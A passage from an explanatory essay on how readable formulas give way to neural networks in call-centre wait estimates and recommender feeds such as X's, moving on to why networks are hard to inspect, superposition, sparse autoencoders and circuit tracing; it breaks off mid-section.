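Other researchers have trained neural networks to replace the calculations of queueing theory. *Can machines solve general queueing systems?* (Sherzer, Senderovich and colleagues, 2022) covered single-server queues, which have an exact but laborious solution. A network with about 15,000 parameters reproduced that solution almost perfectly. *Analyzing homogenous and heterogeneous multi-server queues via neural networks* (Sherzer, 2025) covered queues with up to ten servers and any distribution of arrivals and service times, a general case with no exact formula.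 The network receives the number of servers and a few summary figures for each distribution, such as the mean, and returns the long-run probability of each possible number of customers in the system. Its error was below 5% in most cases, and it could analyse 5,000 queues in a fraction of a second.

A manager could use these networks to compare thousands of staffing levels when planning, but they don't predict how long a particular caller will wait. They are easier to check than a network trained on call records, because an engineer can simulate any queue and compare the result with the network's answer, without understanding how the network reached it.

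### Predicting who will hang up

A call centre's past records are a reliable guide only while the centre works the same way. Al-Shakhshir (2026), in *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, tested this with records of 1,037,363 calls about medical imaging to Emory Healthcare in the United States from January 2023 to May 2024. During that time the centre merged groups of agents, trained them to cover for each other and changed its procedures. The share of callers who hung up fell from 8.7% to 2.8%.

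The models predicted whether a caller would hang up, using random forests or CatBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. Some used only the type of call and the date and time, while others also used figures for the previous hour, such as recent waits and the number of agents at work. Al-Shakhshir trained them separately on each of three four-month periods of 2023, then tested them on 300,060 calls from January to May 2024. The main score was the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen abandoned call a higher risk than a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing scores 0.5.

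The best model scored 0.767. Logistic regression, which is much easier to read, scored 0.736. A queueing model scored only 0.561, but this is weak evidence against queue formulas, because Al-Shakhshir estimated its rates over periods of several months while the other models used figures from the previous hour. An attribution method, which divides a prediction among the inputs, ranked the recent time in queue as by far the most important input. The centre didn't announce wait times, so callers were not reacting to an estimate.

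Models trained on the first four months without the hourly figures scored between 0.32 and 0.38 in 2024, which is worse than guessing and means they tended to rank callers in the wrong order. Changes in individual teams' hang-up rates may explain this. In early 2023, 13.9% of callers to the women's imaging team hung up, compared with 1.6% for two other large teams. By 2024, the rate for women's imaging had fallen to 0.5%, while the other two had risen to 4.9% and 4.3%. A model that had learned to predict more hang-ups at women's imaging would have ranked those callers too high. With the hourly figures, the CatBoost model trained on the same early period scored 0.715, but the random forest scored only 0.549.

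Al-Shakhshir recommends retraining every three months and after any major change to how the centre works. Engineers should also keep checking predictions against what callers do, and watch for shifts in the inputs, such as the number of agents available, before accuracy falls. In the study, models tested only on months later than their training data scored 0.079 lower on average than in a standard test that mixed the months. It is unclear whether the 2020 comparison of wait predictors used test calls that came later than its training calls, so its errors may be lower than a centre would see in use.

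Even the best model had limited practical use for individual calls. To catch 90% of the people who would hang up, it had to flag 52% of all calls, and fewer than one in twenty flagged callers hung up. Acting on its warnings saved money only if losing a caller cost at least 12 times as much as an unnecessary intervention.

### What call centres use

Little public evidence shows which predictors call centres use. Most of it consists of software companies' help pages and posts on their forums, which describe what a product can do but not how many centres use it. These sources mostly describe formulas and averages, and none mentions a neural network.

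Google Cloud's *Estimated wait time prediction calculation* gives a full formula. It starts from the average call length in the previous hour, the number of active agents and the number of calls waiting, then adjusts for agents who serve several queues. An agent with two queues counts as 0.5 and one with three counts as 0.3. These fractions are rough guesses, since an agent may spend nearly all day on one queue, but any customer can see them and object. In *CCX Expected Wait Time calculation*, a Cisco employee says another product uses the basic formula, which is the caller's position times the average talk time, divided by the number of agents.

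Cisco's *Estimated Wait Time*, the documentation for its Webex call-centre product, describes an estimate based on the average of recent waits. The calculation excludes any minute in which callers' waits varied too much, and gives no estimate if too few minutes remain. Because such an average includes older waits, it reacts more slowly to changes in demand than an estimate based on the last caller's wait. In the Rotterdam data, averaging several recent waits raised the error for T1 from 44.3 to 48.9.

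Avaya gives less detail about its method but more about the method's weaknesses. *How EWT is calculated* (2012) lists the caller's position in the queue and the rate at which calls leave it as the main inputs. *When to use wait time predictions* (2012) says the estimate works best when at least one call leaves the queue every 30 seconds, and is less accurate when staffing changes often or calls vary widely in length. NICE's *Estimated Wait Time* gives similar warnings but describes the method only as an educated estimate from historical data.

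Some companies keep the method secret. In *Estimated Wait Time Algorithm* (2019), a discussion on the software company Genesys' forum, a user asked how the estimate worked because a customer had noticed that it was sometimes badly off. One reply said the exact calculation was a trade secret. Another said that it used queueing theory and a seven-day average of handling times, and that it tended to be too low when agents served several queues. In *Updated Formula values in Estimated Wait Time (EWT) API* (2025), Genesys announced that its software would start to report which of three methods had produced an estimate, instead of always reporting "BEST". One of the three is called "AI-ADJUSTED-AHT", where AHT stands for average handling time. A learned model may therefore be correcting one number inside a formula, but Genesys doesn't explain the method in the announcement.

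Amazon's call-centre service is also hard to check. In *Amazon Connect launches improved wait time estimates* (2026), AWS promises better estimates but doesn't describe how it calculates them. In *Lack of details around ESTIMATED_WAIT_TIME metric*, a user called david reports searching the documentation without finding out how often the service recalculates a wait.

The move from a formula to a neural network is well documented in research but not in everyday use. If a Genesys or Amazon customer can't explain a wait estimate, the reason may simply be that the company hasn't published its formula.

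### What people lose without the formula

If a call centre replaces its formula with a network, callers probably lose the least. They normally hear only a number, and they benefit if it is more accurate. But a centre that uses the formula can also give a reason for the estimate, such as "there are seven people ahead of you", which the caller can check by listening to the count go down. A centre with a network can still announce the caller's position, using a feature like the one described in AWS's *Amazon Connect launches an API for real-time position in queue* (2025), but the position no longer explains the estimate. If the estimate jumps from two minutes to five while the position stays the same, the centre may not be able to tell the caller why.

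A manager who switches from the formula to a network loses an easy way to plan. With the formula, raising the number of agents from 20 to 28 cuts the wait in the first example from 140 seconds to 100. The manager could change the number of agents in the network's inputs and get a new estimate, but the estimate could be badly wrong. Call centres put more agents on duty when they expect a rush, so in past data, more agents may go with longer waits, much as asthma went with a lower risk of death in the pneumonia records. Fitted splines could contain the same mistake, but the manager could plot the curve for the number of agents, see it rising, and know not to use it for planning.

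The engineer loses the most when a network replaces the formula, because an engineer can trace a formula's error to its cause. The Genesys employee explained that the estimates were low because the formula counted an agent with two queues as fully available to both, so the company knew which part to correct. If a new computer system makes calls last 420 seconds instead of 350, an engineer can change one number in the formula, and the estimate for a caller with 7 people ahead goes from 140 seconds to 168. An engineer with a network may have to wait for enough new calls, then retrain and test the network, and callers will hear estimates based on the old system until then.

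## Recommendations: from similar items to learned rankings

A recommender system picks a few items to show from thousands or millions. It is harder to check than a call centre's wait estimate, which can be compared with the actual wait, because nobody knows what a user would have done with the items that weren't shown. Engineers usually build these systems to predict actions, such as purchases, likes and replies, and rank items by the predictions. The change from readable formulas to neural networks is much better documented for recommender systems than for call centres, mainly because X (formerly Twitter) has published a large part of the code behind its main feed.

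### Counting who bought both

The simplest personal recommendations come from counting purchases. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, describe a traditional method that compares two items by their cosine similarity. If the only data are who bought what, the formula is

similarity = people who bought both / √(buyers of one × buyers of the other)

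The result is 1 if exactly the same people bought both items, and 0 if nobody did. Here are some invented figures for a shop that has sold a tent to 100 people, a sleeping bag to 64, a torch to 400 and a cookbook to 225:

| Pair | Bought both | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent and sleeping bag | 40 | 40 / 80 | 0.50 |
| Tent and torch | 60 | 60 / 200 | 0.30 |
| Tent and cookbook | 3 | 3 / 150 | 0.02 |
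| Cookbook and sleeping bag | 6 | 6 / 120 | 0.05 |
| Cookbook and torch | 15 | 15 / 300 | 0.05 |

More tent buyers bought the torch than the sleeping bag, but the formula ranks the sleeping bag higher because the torch sells well to everyone. For a customer who owns the tent and the cookbook, the shop can add up each item's similarities to those two products. The sleeping bag scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and the torch scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35.

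The shop can give this customer a true and complete reason: 40 of the 100 people who bought the tent also bought the sleeping bag. It can also say that the tent accounts for 0.50 of the 0.55. Anyone with the sales records can check both statements, but neither explains why people want the two items together.

The basic formula exaggerates the similarity of rare items. If a whistle's only buyer is also the only buyer of a map case, the two items have a similarity of 1. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues therefore add a constant, the shrink term, to the denominator. With a shrink term of 10, the similarity of the whistle and map case falls to 1/11, or 0.09, while that of the tent and sleeping bag falls only to 40/90, or 0.44.

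### Scores from embeddings

Counting doesn't help when two items have no buyers in common, which is the case for most pairs in a large catalogue. Matrix factorization fills the gaps by giving every user and every item an embedding, a learned list of numbers. The score is the product of the two lists:

score = u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂ + …

where the u's belong to the user and the v's to the item. Training adjusts both lists until the scores are close to the ratings that users have given. Two users can end up with similar embeddings without having rated any of the same items, because other people's ratings connect them.

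It is tempting to read the numbers as tastes, with perhaps one for comedy and one for violence. But nothing in the training gives them a meaning. These two sets of embeddings, again invented, produce identical scores:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (2.0, −1.0) |
| Film A | (3, 1) | (2.6, −1.8) |
| Film B | (1, 4) | (3.8, 1.6) |

Version 2 is version 1 after a rotation, which changes five of the six numbers but still gives film A a score of 7 and film B a score of 6. Someone who took the second number to mean "comedy" would conclude from version 1 that this user likes comedies and from version 2 that the user dislikes them. This problem is worse than the one with the two measurements of floor area, because more varied data could have decided between those models, while no rating could decide between these two versions. The usual penalty on large numbers doesn't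 help either, because a rotation leaves the length of each list unchanged.

The service can still tell a user that it recommended a film "because you watched film C" if the two films' embeddings, which are lists of numbers, are close. But the user's own embedding was computed from all of their ratings together, so film C may have had little effect on the recommendation. The service also no longer has a simple count to support the explanation.

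### Networks that predict actions

Social networks have to rank posts that may be only minutes old, and they do it in stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes the version of X's feed that the company published in September 2025. This version gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, scores each one with a neural network, removes those that break a rule, and mixes the rest with advertisements.

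The network estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking or replying, and a separate formula combines the estimates. Twitter's 2023 ranking network worked in the same way and had thousands of inputs, many of which engineers designed by hand. One is an account's reputation score, calculated by applying PageRank (a method for ranking web pages by their links) to data on who follows whom and scaling the result to between 0 and 100.

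So a person can understand many of the inputs to a network of this type, but not how the network combines them. An engineer can look up that an author's reputation is 80, but can't tell from the network's parameters whether this raised or lowered the predicted chance of a like for this user and this post. In the tent example, by contrast, each past purchase had its own term in the sum.

### Transformers that take in a history

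In January 2026, X published code for a new ranking model. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it processes a sequence of the user's recent actions instead of pieces of text. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the sequence covers the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

A transformer starts with an embedding for each element of the sequence. In each layer, a calculation called attention sets how much each element draws on each of the others, then mixes their embeddings in those proportions. Because the proportions depend on the elements themselves, a past like of a football post might strongly affect the score of a post about a match but barely affect the score of a recipe. Its effect could also change after the user likes something else.

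X's engineers restricted the model's attention so that it scores each candidate post using the user's history but not the other candidates, according to *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation that accompanies the code. A post's score therefore doesn't depend on which other posts are in the same batch, and X can reuse it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the code, describes a store of up to 750 scored posts that lasts for three minutes, which is why refreshing the feed may bring back much the same posts.

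An earlier stage still uses the product of two embeddings. To find posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow, X computes one embedding for the user and one for each post, and picks the posts with the largest products. X calculates these embeddings with neural networks instead of looking them up in a table, as matrix factorization does.

A feed with such a model could show the explanation "because you liked a post about football", which might well be right, but no single term in the calculation corresponds to that like. The like changes the embeddings of other elements, these change others in the next layer, and the final probability depends on all of them.

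### Simple methods in academic tests

When a service replaces counts with neural networks, users lose clear reasons for its recommendations, so it matters how much accuracy they gain. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found 18 papers, presented at four leading conferences from 2015 to 2018, that proposed deep-learning methods for picking a user's top few items. Where the code or data wasn't public, they wrote to the papers' authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce the results of only seven.

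They then compared each of the seven methods with simple ones, including item-to-item similarity and recommending the most popular items to everyone. They tuned each simple method by trying 35 settings. Six of the seven neural methods often did worse than at least one simple method. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. In a later, larger study summarized by Bekavac and Mayer, simple methods outperformed 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches from the same years.

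One of the seven was the Collaborative Memory Network, published in 2018. The test hides one item that each user chose, then counts how often the method puts that item in its top five:

| Dataset | Most popular items | Item-to-item similarity | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike-a | 18.0% | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| Pinterest | 16.7% | 69.7% | 68.7% |
| Epinions | 54.3% | 38.2% | 42.0% |

The differences on the first two datasets are small, and the network slightly beat item-to-item similarity on CiteULike-a when the top ten recommendations were scored instead of the top five. But the original paper had reported that the network beat every rival on every measure. It had compared the network with item-to-item similarity without the shrink term, and hadn't reported how the rival methods were tuned. On Epinions, where users' choices were concentrated on a few items, recommending the same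 popular items to everybody worked best, a method the original paper had not tested.

These results show that many researchers used weak comparisons, but they leave open whether neural networks can recommend well, since the seven papers covered only one type of task and the other eleven couldn't be tested. The field's tests have not become much more varied since. In *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, Said and Bellogín (2026) reviewed papers from a leading conference's reproducibility track from 2020 to 2025 and found that most relied on the same few datasets, measures and test procedures as earlier work.

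### Why a live service can get a different result

In 2025 and 2026, companies nevertheless reported that larger models had won live tests on their own services. A live test gives the new ranking to some users and the old one to others, then compares what the two groups do. Other companies are moving in the same direction as X. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" of Facebook, Instagram and Threads. (LLMs, or large language models, are the transformers behind chatbots.)

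Both sets of results can be right. Epinions contains about 660,000 observations, which is very little for training a network with millions of parameters, while a large platform collects far more every day. The academic datasets also leave out most of the information a platform has, including the order and timing of each user's actions and the content of each post. If the data only list who chose what, counting already extracts much of the information. Content matters a great deal for a feed, because a five-minute-old post has almost no history to count.

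The tests also measure different things. The academic test counts a film the user would have loved but had never heard of as a mistake, because the hidden item was something else. A live test can show the user the film and record what happens. But a live test usually measures what the company wants to increase, such as time spent in the app, and a model can score well by showing people things they can't resist and later regret.

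Outsiders also can't check a live test. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues classed research that relied only on a company's private data as not reproducible, so most industrial results would fail their first requirement. The strongest evidence for large models therefore comes from companies that chose to use them, and it usually doesn't include a comparison with a carefully tuned simple method. A shop with a few thousand customers has little reason to expect the same gains.

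### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter first published its code on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The code covered the stages of the feed and the procedure for training the ranking network, but Twitter withheld the trained network and the data.

It did publish the formula that combined the network's predictions:

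score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. OpenTweet, a company that sells software for posting on X, lists weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author answers, −74 for a block or mute, and −369 for a report.

The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular user will take that action, not by the number of likes or replies a post already has. Many people miss this. OpenTweet, for example, concluded that a post with 100 likes scores lower than one with four replies that the author answers. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The three terms are 0.05, 0.135 and −0.0369, for a total of about 0.148. Reports have a huge weight partly because they are so rare.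 If their weight were −0.5, they would have almost no effect on any score.

The code also contained a readable rule that many users cared about. When a paying subscriber with a blue badge posted, Twitter multiplied the post's score by 4 for that subscriber's followers and by 2 for other users.

### What changed in 2025

X's September 2025 update dropped these multipliers, and Bekavac and Mayer found that X instead gave the badge to the ranking network as an input. Outsiders could read the old rule in one line of code, but they can't tell from the new code whether the badge raises a post's score, lowers it or does neither, because that depends on trained parameters that X didn't publish. X's engineers could find out by scoring the same posts with and without the badge, and the two researchers suggest that outside investigators ask for this test.

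The researchers reached this finding by tracing each decision backwards from the finished feed through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the working code depended on something that X had withheld, such as a model, a list or a setting. All 30 action weights defaulted to zero, so the formula would score every post zero with its published settings. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the feed no longer used. They would have counted these as further gaps if they hadn't checked which code the feed still used.

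The update added labels from Grok, X's language model, which could mark a post as spam, low quality or "slop". Anyone could read the rule that removed posts marked as spam, but X had not published the instructions that defined spam for Grok.

### The releases of 2026

X published a new code repository in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X as saying it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Features are inputs, and heuristics are rules of thumb.

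In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said it couldn't support real auditing. X had removed the action weights "for security reasons" and hadn't published a trained model. The main formula in the 2023 version already used predicted probabilities, so Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, overstated the change when he told Engadget that the 2023 version had used the actual numbers of likes and shares while the new one used predictions. The real difference is in how the network makes its predictions, since engineers used to choose thousands of inputs and the transformer now does much of that work.

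X published more in May and August:

| Release | Action weights | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published separately from the code | Withheld |
| September 2025 | All zero in the code, real values withheld | Withheld |
| January 2026 | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | None in the documentation | A small one that anyone can run |
| August 2026 | Published | The one in live use still withheld |

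The May model has two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers each. It comes with a script that finds candidate posts and ranks them, so a programmer can run both steps without training anything.

On 13 August, X published 10 to 15 times as much code as before, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). JOPR found about 60 predictions and their weights in the new version. A like is still worth 0.5, while a reply has fallen to 5 and a report to −234. X's engineers added a code comment to correct the popular belief, based on dividing 234 by 0.5, that one report cancels 468 likes. X updated the repository again on 10 September, according to SpaceXAI's GitHub page.

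The August code shows that X's statement about hand-engineered features is narrower than it sounds. The transformer may work out a post's appeal from the user's history, but people still choose what happens to the score afterwards. JOPR lists five adjustments, and several are easy to read:

- X multiplies the score of a post from an account that the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same reduction.
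- An author's first post in the ranking keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth 34%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where k is the number of posts by that author already ranked.
- X can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth place, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it.

Another rule changes a weight instead of the final score. When the user and the person who wrote an original post follow each other, the weight on a reply rises from 5 to 20. This helps the post only if the model predicts that the user will reply.

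### Whether the code shows why a post appeared

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued after the 2023 release that ranking code can't answer this question. His essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the following argument:

1. Nobody writes down in code how to rank posts. Models learn it from records of what users did.
2. Publishing those models or records would violate users' privacy, so a platform can't do it.
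3. Outsiders therefore can't run the models.
4. So they can't find out why a user saw a particular post, or why the feed tends to amplify certain kinds of content.

Narayanan thought the most useful thing Twitter released was the list of action weights, which wasn't in the code. He added that even a readable rule could be misleading. Doubling the score of a subscriber's post could more than double its audience or have a smaller effect, because a higher score brings more views, users react to what they see, and their reactions change later predictions.

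X now disagrees with his conclusion. When X published the August code, its vice president of product, Keith Coleman, listed "Why am I seeing this post?" among the questions he wanted the public to be able to answer for themselves. X had also given researchers early access, and they had trained and run its scoring model on their own. Pensler notes in *Auf GitHub* that these researchers were not identified.

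An example shows how far the August code goes. Suppose that X's model makes these predictions for two original posts, and ignore all other actions:

| | Post A, from a followed account | Post B, from a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 12% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 1.2% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Weighted sum | 0.0766 | 0.0966 |
| After the reduction for strangers | 0.0766 | 0.0725 |

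Post A comes first even though the model expects the user to like post B more. This happens because X reduces the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter, and without that reduction post B would have come first. Anyone can now give this precise and correct explanation, which nobody outside X could have given in January.

But the explanation starts from the probabilities, which outsiders don't have. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, lists the live model's trained parameters among the things X withheld. To reconstruct a real ranking, a user would also need their own history as the model received it, the other candidates at that moment, and the settings of any experiment they were part of.

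Outsiders can run the small model from May, which weakens the third step of Narayanan's argument. They can check that a post's score doesn't depend on the rest of its batch, or delete a like from an invented history and see what changes. But they can't assume that the live model would react the same way, and neither can researchers who train their own model. Narayanan points out that models with the same training data but different designs usually behave more alike than models with the same design but different data. A test that proves the code works may therefore reveal little about what X's users see.

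His point about privacy still applies to the live model. According to JOPR, X's system includes a learned embedding for each user in addition to the recent history. If X published these embeddings, it would reveal a summary of each user's past behavior. X could avoid this by letting users run the live model on their own data without releasing the parameters. A user could then remove one like and see whether a post moved down. That would answer part of Coleman's question, although the user still wouldn't know how the network had produced the change.

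Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes because, as Bekavac and Mayer note, outsiders generally have no way to confirm this.

The August release included a tool that lets users download any labels X has attached to their account or posts in the past month. The labels can show that X marked a post as spam, but not why, because X withholds the prompts that define them. *Demoted, but not labelled*, by the blogger onyxdigital, quotes a code comment saying that X excluded the prompts "to reduce gameability of the system". onyxdigital also found a class of accounts whose posts X can demote without adding a label, so the absence of labels doesn't prove that X hasn't demoted an account's posts.

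Coleman suggested that users give the code and their account data to a chatbot and ask what affects their posts, according to Social Media Today. A chatbot could find the rule that cuts an author's fourth post to 34% of its score, which might help a user who posts ten times every morning. But if a post ranked low because of the transformer's prediction, the chatbot would find no rule in the code to explain it and could only guess at the reason.

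## Why learned patterns are hard to inspect

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reached a result. Its owner may keep it secret. The people it affects may not be able to read code or mathematics. Or the algorithm may be so large, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even experts with full access can't follow it.

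Publishing an algorithm removes the secrecy but not the other obstacles to understanding it. When X published its ranking code, most users lacked the skill to read it, but a programmer could explain to them that X cuts a post's score by a quarter if they don't follow its author. No programmer could explain the live model's predictions in the same way, even if X published all the model's trained parameters.

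### Parameters and switches

A linear model with ten inputs has 11 parameters: one weight per input and a constant. Suppose that a call centre replaces it with a modest neural network that has two layers of 64 units between the ten inputs and the output:

| Part of the network | Weights | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 10 × 64 = 640 | 64 | 704 |
| Second layer | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
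| Output | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Whole network | 4,800 | 129 | 4,929 |

A person reading one parameter a second could read the linear model in 11 seconds and the network in 82 minutes. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest has 60 million parameters and would take almost two years.

Someone who read all 4,929 parameters would still struggle to say what one input does, because each unit outputs zero when its sum is negative. In the house-price network, two such units were enough to make an extra year of age lower one estimate and raise another.

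In the call centre's network, each input reaches the output by 4,096 routes, one for every pairing of a first-layer unit with a second-layer unit. A route contributes the product of its three weights only when both of its units are on, and any of the ten inputs can switch units on or off. For one call, an engineer could add up the active routes to get a linear formula with 11 numbers, but that formula holds only for calls that switch on the same units. The first layer alone can divide the possible calls into as many as 184 billion regions, each with its own set of active units. Most of these regions would never contain a real call, but nobody can tell which ones matter by reading the parameters.

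In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard argues that neural networks are hard to follow because of their size, not their switches, and even suggests that no small model is opaque. His test is to take a readable model, add one typical property of neural networks, and see whether people can still read it. One example has two switches in a row and returns x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that, which is no harder to follow than an income tax. A decision tree with a million questions is unreadable even though it contains no neural network.

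Søgaard's appeal to size does not easily explain why a short rule can be hard to inspect. One such rule multiplies a number by one minus itself and then by four, and repeats this forty times. It fits on one line, yet nobody can explain by looking at it why one starting number leads to 0.2 and a nearly identical one to 0.9. Søgaard could answer that forty repetitions are a form of size, as he does for long chains of switches, but then the number of steps matters as well as the number of parameters.

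He treats how a parameter got its value as a separate question, and attributes the difficulty of answering it to the training procedure. A linear model's best parameters can be calculated with algebra, and they are the same whatever order the data come in. A network learns from one small batch after another, so two copies with the same starting values and the same data in a different order will depend on different examples. Even in a network with two parameters, it is hard to trace how they got their values unless someone has kept a full record of the training.

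The order of the units within a layer is also arbitrary. An engineer could arrange ten units in any of 3,628,800 orders, moving their connections with them, without changing any output. So if an engineer spends months working out what unit 17 does, that knowledge may be useless after the call centre retrains the network from scratch. Al-Shakhshir recommended retraining the models of callers hanging up this way every three months.

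### How three concepts share two units

The network would be easier to read if each unit responded to one thing that a person could name. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention units in image networks that do, such as those that respond to curves, but report that such units seem to be rare in large language models, where one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Their explanation, called superposition, is that a network can store more concepts than it has units.

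Suppose that two units have to record whether a post is about football, cooking or politics. (These units have no cut-off at zero, so their values can be negative.) Football is the pair (1, 0), cooking is (−0.5, 0.87) and politics is (−0.5, −0.87). On a sheet of paper these are three arrows, 120 degrees apart. A post about two topics gets the sum of their pairs. To recover a topic, a later layer multiplies the two values by that topic's pair, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero:

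| The post is about | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Football recovered | Cooking recovered | Politics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Politics | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Football and cooking | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly for posts about a single topic. But an inspector who looked only at unit 1 would see the same value for cooking and politics, and would need both units to tell them apart. Unit 1 is used for three concepts, and cooking is spread over two units. When a post covers two topics, each comes out at half strength, and a post about all three looks the same as a post about none.

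Sharing therefore works best when few concepts occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training small networks to compress five invented features, some more important than others, into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

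Real layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular arrows grows exponentially with the number of units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sums up the conditions in a line:

active concepts ≪ units ≪ concepts ≪ combinations of active concepts

where ≪ means "far fewer than". According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare concepts are the natural candidates for sharing, since they seldom collide.

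Training does not discourage sharing. It changes the wait-time network's parameters only to reduce the gap between estimated and actual waits. Having one unit for "lunchtime rush" and another for "staff shortage" would not in itself reduce that gap, and if a jumbled arrangement predicted slightly better, training would favour it. A useful pattern may also have no name. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no scientist yet understands.

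### Separating the concepts again

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the sharing. Its input, x, is the list of activations in one layer of the original network, meaning the values that the layer's units take for a particular input. It converts x into a longer list, h, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ to minimize

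loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the sum of the values in h, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The post about football and cooking had activations of (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with one unit for each topic could rebuild them exactly from football 1, cooking 1 and politics 0, or from football 2, cooking 2 and politics 1. The penalty favours the first answer, which is correct, because its values add up to 2 rather than 5. No method could recover the topics of the post about all three, because its activations are (0, 0), but the network's later layers can't recover them from those two units either.

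Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. After training, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and names the unit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies of the method in language processing, treats such a name as a hypothesis. A few well-chosen examples are weak evidence for it. Testing the unit on new inputs gives better evidence, especially if they include near misses, such as a post about rugby for a unit named "football".

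### Tracing circuits in language models

A list of active concepts doesn't show how the model used them. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are chains of concepts or components where each affects the next. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have stored the whole fact, or it may have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If a researcher replaces the activations for Texas with those for California and the answer changes to Sacramento, the two-step account looks much more likely. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got this result with one of the company's Claude models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

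*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes a transformer easier to trace by leaving it with fewer active connections. The researchers then switched off components one by one to find the smallest circuit that accounted for 90% of a prediction. Depending on the task and model, the circuits in the sparser models had between 5.4 and 97 times fewer connections.

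An edit can change a model's answer without showing how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others, which a small invented case can illustrate. Suppose one activation is 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, but no later layer uses it. A second activation is always 0, though changing it would affect later layers. A researcher who doesn't know this picks the direction that weights the two equally, and copies the value along it from a positive review to a negative one. The negative review's activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second activation now affects the later layers, so the model classifies the review as positive. The researcher would conclude that the model uses this direction to classify reviews, but it normally uses other activations.

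Switching off parts of a model to see which ones matter can also make important parts look unimportant. If two circuits do the same job, switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, so both seem unimportant.

### Concepts inside recommenders

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied sparse autoencoders to recommender systems. Films and songs come with genres and tags, so researchers can check the name they give a unit against those labels.

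Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained small transformers to predict the next film or song from a user's history, without genre data. Each layer had 64 units, and their main autoencoder expanded one layer to 2,048. For each film genre, they found the autoencoder unit whose activation correlated best with it. These correlations averaged 0.44, compared with 0.20 when they chose from the original 64 units. Having more units to choose from favors the autoencoder, but the result hardly depended on its size above 256 units. The correlation was highest for horror, at 0.71, and lowest for crime, at 0.29. Other units responded to Japanese animation, films from the 1980s, or the *Star Wars* series.

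Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, worked with the embeddings of two simpler recommenders, one based on matrix factorization and the other on a small neural network. A recommender's output depends on the user's embedding and the item's embedding together, so they added a term to the loss:

average of (original score − score from the rebuilt embeddings)²

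They asked GPT-4.5, a language model, to name each unit from the items that activated it most strongly, then measured how many of the top 50 films had the matching genre label:
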